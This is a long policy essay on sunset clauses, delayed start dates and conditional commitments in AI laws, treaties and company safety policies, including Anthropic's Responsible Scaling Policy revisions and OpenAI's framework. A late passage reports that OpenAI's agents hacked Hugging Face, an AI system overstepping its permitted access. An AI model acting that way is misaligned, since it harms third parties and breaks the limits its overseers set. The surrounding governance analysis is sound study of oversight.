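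The most ambitious fixed-term proposal for AI in the United States was a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI regulations, which the House of Representatives passed as part of a budget bill in May 2025. Government Technology's *As Regulation Ban Looms, California Issues Frontier AI Study* describes how California's experts published their advice on regulating frontier AI while Congress was still considering the ban. In late June, two senators agreed to shorten the ban to five years, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, and it never took effect. In November 2026 California was planning to expand its AI law.

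The moratorium would have passed a perpetuities test because it was certain to end after ten years. But nobody could explain why ten years was right, and the ease with which negotiators halved it suggests that the number had little justification. The state rules would have remained suspended until 2035, whatever AI models did in the meantime. The incidents of 2026 would have happened about a year into the moratorium, and only a new act of Congress could have ended it early. If the aim was to give Congress time to write a national law, the moratorium could have ended when that law took effect or after two years, whichever came first. That would have tied the wait to its purpose and limited the harm if Congress never acted.

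Colorado used a fixed start date in a similar way. In May 2024 it passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect on 1 February 2026. They could not agree on changes, so in a special session in August 2025 they moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

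Legislators treated this law's start date as a deadline for renegotiating its text and postponed the date when they missed it, though at signing any judge would have approved the law as an ordinary delayed one. The EU's high-risk rules have much the same history. In both places, opponents of the law had more to gain from postponing its start than from an expiry date years away. A long delay before a duty begins gives regulators time to prepare, but it also gives the affected companies another chance to change the law before anyone has seen it work.

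Sunset clauses in AI laws are too recent to show whether an expiry date produces a serious review, so the best evidence comes from older laws. In 1976 Colorado became the first state to put its agencies on a schedule of expiry dates, and about three dozen states followed within a few years. Roughly a third of them later repealed or suspended the system, largely because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas has kept the system it adopted in 1977. A commission with its own staff studies each agency about every twelve years, and the agency closes unless the legislature renews it. Texas has abolished several dozen agencies this way and renewed most of the others, usually with changes.

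Congress's record with the USA PATRIOT Act is less encouraging. Congress passed the law six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent, and over the next five years it renewed the other two several times with little change. One of the two was the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, a practice most of the public learned about only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. At the next expiry date, in June 2015, the two powers lapsed for a day, and Congress restored them only with a ban on the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on another extension.

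The expiry dates alone had not produced a thorough review. Legislators also needed information that the agencies using the powers had kept secret, and once they had it, the approaching deadline forced them to act. Texas gets its information from a permanent staff. An AI sunset clause also needs one of these sources, because developers know the most about how their models are trained and may prefer not to share it.

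A sunset can also end a rule without lawmakers deciding that it should end. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted to attach an extension of the ban to another bill, but that bill failed. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired that September.

The effect of a sunset therefore depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. The Commission's power to adjust parts of the AI Act renews automatically every five years unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas the American weapons ban lapsed because legislators did not renew it. For a safety duty on AI developers, automatic renewal with a compulsory public review is safer, since a busy or divided legislature could otherwise let the duty lapse by accident. A moratorium on such duties should instead end unless legislators vote to continue it.

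## Conditional and expiring obligations in international agreements

A legislature can correct a badly chosen start date by majority vote, but treaty parties usually need one another's consent. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties between states, an amendment does not normally bind a party that refuses to join it. Drafters therefore try to settle in advance how later events will affect the obligations.

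### How treaties start and stop

By default, a treaty enters into force when every state that negotiated it has agreed to be bound. Most large treaties set an easier condition, but a demanding one can keep a treaty from taking effect for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it. The treaty sets no deadline and only allows the states that have ratified it to meet and discuss how to speed up ratification.

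States have some duties before a treaty enters into force. Under article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. A state that has ratified has the same duty, provided the treaty's entry into force is not "unduly delayed". The Convention does not define this delay in years. Once in force, a treaty normally remains so even if withdrawals reduce the number of parties below the minimum required for its entry into force.

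*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveyed the main arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies the conditions under which it has served its purpose and should end. Some have a fixed term instead, but the parties may stop complying before it ends. The 1991 START treaty, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear forces, had a 15-year term and allowed five-year extensions. Its eventual successor, New START, had a ten-year term. The parties extended it by five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended.

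Many treaties also let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". The withdrawing state makes that judgment itself, and even the notice period can cause a dispute. Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice (not six, as Finke writes). North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, saying that only one day of the notice remained. Many states still do not recognise the withdrawal.

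### When the treaty has no clause for the change

A party that wants to leave a treaty with no suitable exit clause can try to invoke two articles of the Vienna Convention. Article 61 covers impossibility, which arises when something indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared, such as a river that has dried up. Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The party must show that the parties did not foresee the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A party cannot use either article if its own breach caused the problem.

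The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)*, decided in 1997, shows how hard this is to prove. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to jointly build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because of the risks to the environment and to Budapest's water supply. Czechoslovakia then started building a substitute on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end in six days, and in October Czechoslovakia diverted the river into the substitute.

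Hungary argued that performance was impossible because the joint, environmentally sound investment the parties had agreed on no longer existed. The court replied that the treaty already let the parties rebalance economic and environmental aims by negotiation, and that joint operation had failed in the first place because Hungary had left most of its share unbuilt. The judges also noted that the states drafting the Vienna Convention had refused to extend article 61 to a party in serious financial difficulty.

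The court rejected the argument from changed circumstances, though it seemed stronger. Between 1977 and 1992, communism had collapsed in both countries, the project had become less profitable, and scientists had learned more about its environmental effects. The court held that the two governments' politics were not an essential basis for an agreement about electricity, floods and shipping. The lower profits did not radically transform the parties' obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, since the treaty contained articles for taking account of it. The court added that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed "only in exceptional cases".

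Hungary also claimed a state of necessity. The court said that necessity might excuse a state from performing for a time, leaving the treaty "dormant", but that the duty to perform would revive once the necessity ended. Finally, Hungary relied on Czechoslovakia's breach, but that breach came with the diversion in October, so a termination in May was premature. The treaty therefore remained in force, although both sides had broken it.

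The judges gave later events much more weight when deciding what the parties should do next. The Gabčíkovo power plant had been running for nearly five years, and neither side still wanted to operate it in the way that would have required the second dam, at Nagymaros. The court said that a remedy that might have been correct in 1989 or 1992 "could be a miscarriage of justice" in 1997, and accepted that there was no longer any point in building the Nagymaros dam. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, they were to run the substitute dam jointly.

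In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice left the final arrangement to the parties because international judges cannot rewrite a treaty as a probate court rewrites a will. According to the court's press release, Hungary and Slovakia had to negotiate in good faith, find a satisfactory solution for the water flowing into the old riverbed, and compensate each other for the damage.

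Slovakia, which had succeeded Czechoslovakia as a party to the treaty, asked for a further judgment in 1998, saying Hungary was unwilling to carry out the first. The International Court of Justice's press release *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (2017) records that Slovakia dropped the request after 19 years, while both states kept the right to ask again. TASR, the Slovak news agency, has since reported seven rounds of talks in less than six months on a possible new agreement, more than 25 years after the first judgment.

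Article 62 resembles Connecticut's rule on premarital agreements, because it lets later events undo an agreement that was valid when the parties signed it. But its requirements are far stricter, and a party to an AI treaty would struggle to meet them. Finke thinks it might apply if a state outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. That change would be important but hardly unforeseen, since Finke's own proposal includes a withdrawal clause for it. Fast technical progress would be an equally weak argument, because AI treaty negotiators expect it. The Danube judgment also suggests that a review clause makes an Article 62 plea harder to establish, since it gives the parties another way to deal with change. The parties should therefore write any exit they expect to need into the treaty.

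### The Non-Proliferation Treaty after 25 years

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the best-known example of parties agreeing in advance to judge a treaty later. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, after Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states had ratified it. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all parties promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Some of the countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy, did not want to be bound forever. Article X(2) therefore required a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force, where a majority of the parties would decide whether it should continue indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods".

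The conference opened in New York in April 1995. The nuclear powers, Canada and many other countries wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely. They argued that a country can safely do without nuclear weapons only if it expects its neighbours to do the same, and that an approaching end date would encourage everyone to prepare for the treaty's collapse. Indonesia and ten other states proposed a series of 25-year periods, each following automatically unless a majority objected. They feared that a permanent treaty would give the nuclear powers little reason to disarm.

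On 11 May the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, because a majority clearly supported this. In return, the states without nuclear weapons got stronger reviews every five years, a set of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. One of the goals was to finish negotiating the test-ban treaty by 1996. The negotiators met that deadline, but the test-ban treaty has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-free zone. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by more than half since 1995, though mostly through reductions by the United States and Russia. The critics were right that the states without nuclear weapons were giving up leverage, but nobody can show that a second 25-year term would have produced more disarmament.

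By 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had evidence that nobody had in 1970. South Africa had dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty, and Ukraine had agreed to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory. But inspectors had also uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which was a party. As under wait-and-see, the parties judged the treaty by what had happened. However, a future interest in property either vests in time or fails, whereas the states had to decide whether the treaty was still worth having.

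Article X(2) offered several ways to continue the treaty but did not let a majority end it immediately, which protected it from a small group of states that might have preferred to block any extension. The article did not say what would happen if no option won a majority, so a divided conference could have left the treaty's future unclear.

### Termination and snapback in the Iran deal

In the nuclear deal of 14 July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with the EU. The deal was a political agreement rather than a treaty. Six days later the UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which provided for ending earlier UN sanctions and gave that relief legal force.

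The 2015 Iran nuclear deal tied obligations to both events and dates. Sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, when international inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. A further stage was to begin on 18 October 2023, or when the inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, whichever came first. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 was to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless the old sanctions had returned by then.

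UN sanctions on Iran could return through a procedure known as snapback. A participant in the nuclear deal first had to notify the Security Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The old sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions relief. A permanent member could therefore end the relief by vetoing that resolution, but it could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

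The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and tried to use its snapback provision to restore UN sanctions in August 2020. It argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Most of the Security Council replied that a state could not leave the deal and keep its rights under it, and they ignored the American claim that sanctions had returned. The US government withdrew the claim in 2021.

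France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave their own notice on 28 August 2025. The 30 days would end on 27 September, three weeks before the resolution was due to expire. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the relief. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, and again only four members supported it. That weekend, the three European governments announced that the sanctions had returned.

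The Europeans had a strong factual case. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, and its stockpile of enriched uranium was more than forty times the permitted size. The Europeans argued that they were still participants, had started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, and had offered to postpone snapback if Iran restored inspections and resumed talks.

Iran, Russia and China argued that the notice was invalid. Iran had begun to exceed the limits only after the United States abandoned the deal, and they considered this a permitted response. They said that the Europeans had themselves broken the deal by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023, and had not completed the dispute procedure. In their view, the old sanctions never returned, and on 18 October 2025 the three governments declared that Resolution 2231 had expired.

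International law gives some support to the argument that a state in breach cannot complain of the other side's breach. The International Court of Justice applied a similar principle against Hungary, whose own conduct had led Czechoslovakia to divert the Danube. But Resolution 2231 did not expressly require the state giving notice to have kept all its own promises. The Europeans have the better reading of the text, though no court has ruled on the question.

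Snapback was in some ways very well drafted, with an exact waiting period, a fixed final date and a clear result if the Council did nothing. Because the process took 30 days, the Europeans knew that a notice given much after 17 September would be too late. But the parties had not agreed who could decide whether a notice was valid, so states that accepted the same dates disagreed about which sanctions were in force.

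### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI, mainly by public authorities, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and the convention does not cover national defence.

In late October 2026 the convention needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. It will enter into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last of these. If the fifth ratification arrived on 15 January 2027, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

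The Council of Europe's Secretary General receives the ratifications, so it is hard to dispute whether the trigger has occurred. But the trigger has no deadline, so there will never be a date on which the convention has officially failed. In the meantime, signatories have a duty not to defeat the convention's purpose, which requires much less of them than the convention itself would.

A deadline could require the signatories to meet if the convention was not in force by, say, September 2029, five years after it opened for signature, though it would not force anyone to ratify. At that meeting, they could lower the number of ratifications required, bring the convention into force among the states that had ratified, or abandon it. They can already do any of these by agreement, but nothing obliges them to consider it.

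### Proposals for a treaty that would pause development

No AI treaty in force requires states to stop developing a model when it becomes too dangerous. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose such a treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers would have to submit models above a threshold of computing power to tests during development. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to evaluate models, would choose and revise the threshold. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its developer paused development.

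An institute's finding about a particular model triggers the pause, and computing power only determines which models the institutes examine. This is better than treating computing power itself as the danger, for the reasons that weakened California's threshold. But the proposal does not define "unacceptable". The institutes could ask developers to prove that a risk is below a stated level, as American nuclear regulators do with their goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. For AI, nobody has yet agreed on the level or a reliable way to measure the risk. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

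The proposal is also unclear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. One sentence says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. The next requires a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which would shift the burden to them. An institute might be unable to reach either conclusion. The treaty would need to say whether development stops in the meantime, how many institutes have to agree, and how a pause ends.

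States can make the trigger clearer by agreeing on a test beforehand. Scholefield and colleagues describe researcher Luca Righetti's proposal to work backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers to act. His hypothetical example is a controlled trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon with a model's help. States could agree on the result that would trigger a pause before they knew whose model would be tested. Such a trial would cover only one danger, and it might take longer than the developer needs to finish the model.

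Other proposals restrict development from the start and set no fixed end date. A framework by Cass-Beggs and others, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would forbid development above an unacceptable level of risk until adequate safety mechanisms exist. This has the same weakness as the trust that was to last until the gravel pits were exhausted, because nobody knows when the terminating event will happen. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a moratorium on training above a fixed amount of computing power, based partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The cap would apply whether or not anyone had found a dangerous model, though the parties would meet at least once a year to review the figure.

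Finke's proposal for when a cap should end assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the cap by two years or end it.

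This arrangement allows for the possibility that the parties know too little at the start to write a good trigger. Finke compares several possible triggers and rates a fixed date as easy to verify but a poor guide to whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research is a better guide but harder to verify. An absence of AI accidents is easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an accident. Companies with money at stake would try to satisfy any condition without serving its purpose.

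If the parties agree on nothing, the cap would apparently end at the proposal's five-year limit. This is a weak point, because a government that wanted to resume unrestricted training could refuse every proposed condition and wait. Companies might also prepare for the end date by buying chips and planning large training runs. Finke considers letting a smaller group of signatories approve the conditions, which would make obstruction harder. Another solution, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is to let a majority decide how long to extend the cap but not whether to extend it. That would protect the cap better, though some governments might refuse to sign an agreement that others could prolong.

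Five years may also be too long to leave the cap itself unchanged. Finke accepts that better algorithms and data would continue to improve models trained under it. Models might therefore become dangerous well before the five years are up, without anyone exceeding the cap. Anthropic's disclosure about how little computing power most of its 2026 models needed makes this concern more serious.

Finke would also let a state leave after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a member could leave in time to respond. The notice period would be too long if construction became faster. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, because withdrawal has caused so many disputes under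 earlier treaties.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration that the French president's office published the same day as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch government's copy, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Early reports put the signatories at six countries and ten companies.

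Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build ways of shutting down models under their control. The signatories also promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations and to share information about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadline for any of this. It requires developers to be able to shut down a model, but does not specify a level of danger at which they must do so. It also does not set common risk limits or specify who would decide whether a signatory had complied.

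*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks teeth. That is a fair criticism of its wording, but journalists and employees may still be able to hold the nine large and small AI companies to their public promises. The Call is voluntary, so its validity depends on whether the signatories change what they do. Observers can check in a year whether the promised public repository of evaluations exists, but the Call specifies no consequence either way.

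Neither the United States nor China signed. In November 2024, however, the two countries issued statements in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment also has no trigger or end date, but it needs neither because it applies immediately and does not depend on anything the two governments have yet to learn.

The table compares the main clauses. Some entries for the proposals and the Paris Call are blank because their drafters did not settle those points.

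| Clause | Trigger | Clock | Who judges the facts | If the trigger never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, article X(2) | The 25th anniversary | 25 years from March 1970 | A majority of the parties decides the extension | The date was certain to arrive |
| Iran deal, snapback | A participant's notice of significant non-performance | 30 days, with an end date of 18 October 2025 | Disputed | UN sanctions relief becomes permanent |
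| Council of Europe convention | Five ratifications, at least three by member states | No deadline | The Secretary General receives the ratifications | The convention never binds anyone |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | A finding of unacceptable risk | | AI safety institutes | Development continues under supervision |
| Finke's cap | Agreement on conditions for relaxing it | Five years, with a possible two more | The parties, advised by a new organisation | The cap apparently ends |
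| Paris Call | | | | The promises remain as they are |

Wait-and-see suits the snapback clause best, since a valid notice either took effect before October 2025 or did not. It could also work for Finke's cap if the parties agreed on what happens in a deadlock, and for the Council of Europe's convention if they added a deadline. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues specifies an event, but its parties would first have to define which finding counts. The Paris Call contains nothing for a judge to wait for, but its signatories could change that by setting a date for the first shared evaluations and a test result that would require a shutdown.

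## Conditional safety commitments by AI companies

Several companies that signed the Paris Call had already made more specific promises of their own, in the if-then form that Karnofsky described.

### Karnofsky's if-then commitment

Karnofsky helped to develop the if-then commitment in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. His primer for the Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model that could help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. He calls the capability in the "if" a tripwire. The novice has a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than one in ten, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

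The "then" requires the company to control what users can get from the model and to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who steals them can remove the other protections. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it, and should probably pause further development once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

Directly testing whether a model can help amateurs build a weapon would require amateurs to try it, so developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may still be harmless. Developers can therefore act when a model seems close to the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

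Karnofsky saw the early promises as prototypes for regulation and did not expect voluntary ones to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Concern about rivals was part of the idea almost from the start. He suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop keeping its commitments if a developer that ignored such commitments was close to building more capable models.

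### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for more capable models. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules.

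A footnote in Version 2, from October 2024, contained a much wider exception that did not require an emergency. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, the company would publicly acknowledge that risk and press the US government to regulate.

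Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself in its opening lines as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is clearest for automated research, where Anthropic's threshold is either a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress that probably comes from automation.

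At that point, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and public risk reports with outside review. It recommends much more for the industry, including that a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor its own chief executive could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its models could therefore cross the threshold without the recommended security, and the policy would not generally require the company to stop.

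Anthropic has revised the policy four times since the rewrite. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current in mid-November.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Some of the old promise remains in an appendix about competitors. The appendix contains competitor-contingent commitments, which bind only if rivals act in a stated way or are in a stated position. Two of its three scenarios can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its automated-research threshold.

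**Anthropic in the lead.** This scenario applies if Anthropic has developed such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and release as needed until it has one. The duty lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

**Careful competitors.** This condition applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protections, and delay until it can. The appendix sets no separate end date for this duty, but the condition no longer holds if one competitor relaxes its protections or a careless one catches up.

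If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a serious effort to match it but does not have to delay anything in the meantime.

The table shows when Anthropic would have to hold back a highly capable model because its safeguards were inadequate.

| Competitors with a similar model, or close to one | Must Anthropic delay? |
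|---|---|
| None, on clear evidence | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Some, and strong evidence shows that all are careful | Yes, until it matches their protections |
| Some, and at least one is careless | No |
| Anthropic cannot tell | No clear duty, only its best judgement |

Anthropic intended the third result because it thinks a careful developer achieves little by stopping while a careless one continues. The last row is harder to defend because the company expects that "in many cases" it will not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies. The duty will therefore often be unclear just when caution seems most useful.

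The appendix faced its first serious test in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the automated-research threshold, a judgment based mainly on what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. If a future model was close enough to count as imminent, the first half of the leadership scenario was satisfied.

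The second half of the condition was almost certainly not met. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). With rivals that close, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that none of them would soon build such a model. Only the careful-competitors scenario could then require a delay, and a single careless company would rule that scenario out.

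### Candour or retreat?

Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without any, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, have also stressed this problem and welcomed the company's candour about what it can promise on its own.

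The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve the report. The company must also explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

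Critics say Anthropic presented a promise as unconditional, then made it conditional once keeping it might be expensive. The timing gives them some support, since Anthropic announced that it had met the automated-research threshold less than nine months after dropping the pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed a statement criticising Anthropic's risk-taking more broadly. The Center for AI Safety, which employs Hiscott and Hendrycks, organised the statement.

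Both sides make the old promise sound firmer than it was. Anthropic now describes it as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but the footnote in version 2 already made an exception in case rivals were careless. The collective action problem therefore explains why a company would want an exception, but not why the existing one was inadequate.

The bigger change was to the default. Under version 2, Anthropic had to pause unless a rival's conduct gave it a reason to lower its safeguards. Under Appendix A, it has to pause only if the evidence shows that its rivals are far behind or careful. Anthropic therefore generally no longer has to pause when nobody knows what rivals are doing. The critics are right that this is a substantial retreat, though Karnofsky's escape clause shows that people were worrying about rivals well before Anthropic faced the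 consequences of a pause.

### What a test at signing would have found

We can adapt the possibilities test to a promise like this by asking whether anything could happen that would let the company train a dangerous model without the promised safeguards. In 2023 the emergency exception could have let it do so, and in 2024 a competitor's carelessness could have. In every version, Anthropic could also have done so by amending the policy with its board's approval.

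Every voluntary policy would fail a test that strict, since the company that makes one can always change it. Serious promises would fail along with empty ones, much as the common law struck down gifts because a woman of seventy might have another child. But the test would have been useful as a warning, because a journalist who read the footnote in October 2024 could have reported that the pause was conditional, sixteen months before Anthropic removed it.

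Anthropic used neither exception, and said in the rewritten policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It changed the policy instead, which even a careful reader of the exceptions would probably not have predicted. This was easier because it required the board's approval after consulting the Trust, and publication of the result, whereas using the footnote would have required the company to admit publicly that AI was creating a serious risk and to lobby for regulation.

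When a commitment is signed, its amendment clause deserves at least as much attention as its exceptions. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. If changes that weaken a commitment took effect only six months after publication, employees, customers and legislators would have time to object, and the company could not drop a safeguard in the same week that a new model made it inconvenient.

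### OpenAI's promises about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

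The clause works like the footnote in Anthropic's version 2, because the promise binds OpenAI until a rival's conduct releases it. OpenAI must still keep stronger safeguards than the rival, so it cannot drop them entirely, but if the rival has almost none, slightly more would be enough. The requirement not to increase the overall risk is stricter, though outsiders would struggle to check OpenAI's judgement.

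A third developer could also weaken the promises of both OpenAI and Anthropic by releasing a highly capable model with minimal protections. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards if it met its other conditions. Appendix A would not require Anthropic to delay, because not all of its competitors would be careful. Each company would be acting within its own policy, but the total risk could rise because neither policy accounts for how the other company would respond.

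In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

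Most competitor-contingent commitments give a company a reason to relax its safeguards when a rival makes progress, whereas OpenAI's charter gives it a reason to stop competing. OpenAI would first have to conclude that the rival was both ahead and trustworthy. The charter names nobody else who could make that judgement and sets no date by which OpenAI must consider the question. OpenAI still competes with every other leading developer, so it evidently does not think the condition has been met.

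### Slowing down without a trigger

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, his two main reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek international coordination with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access regardless of what others did.

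Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf objects that the industry should not police itself, least of all when led by the company that was winning the race.

Anthropic went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" but described several steps the company was taking alone. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the training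 delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

The delay counts against Mowshowitz's prediction a month earlier that Anthropic would not slow down alone, but it may not have been very expensive. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, though one morning's trading is a poor measure of what a delay costs. The delay was also a decision rather than a promise, since no clause in Appendix A appears to have required it and Anthropic could end it at any time.

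A new waiting rule is closer to a real commitment. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for a similar rule in law. Fourteen days may be too short to uncover a subtle problem, but the period is fixed and does not depend on competitors. An evaluator inside the company could check whether Anthropic had complied. The company also planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

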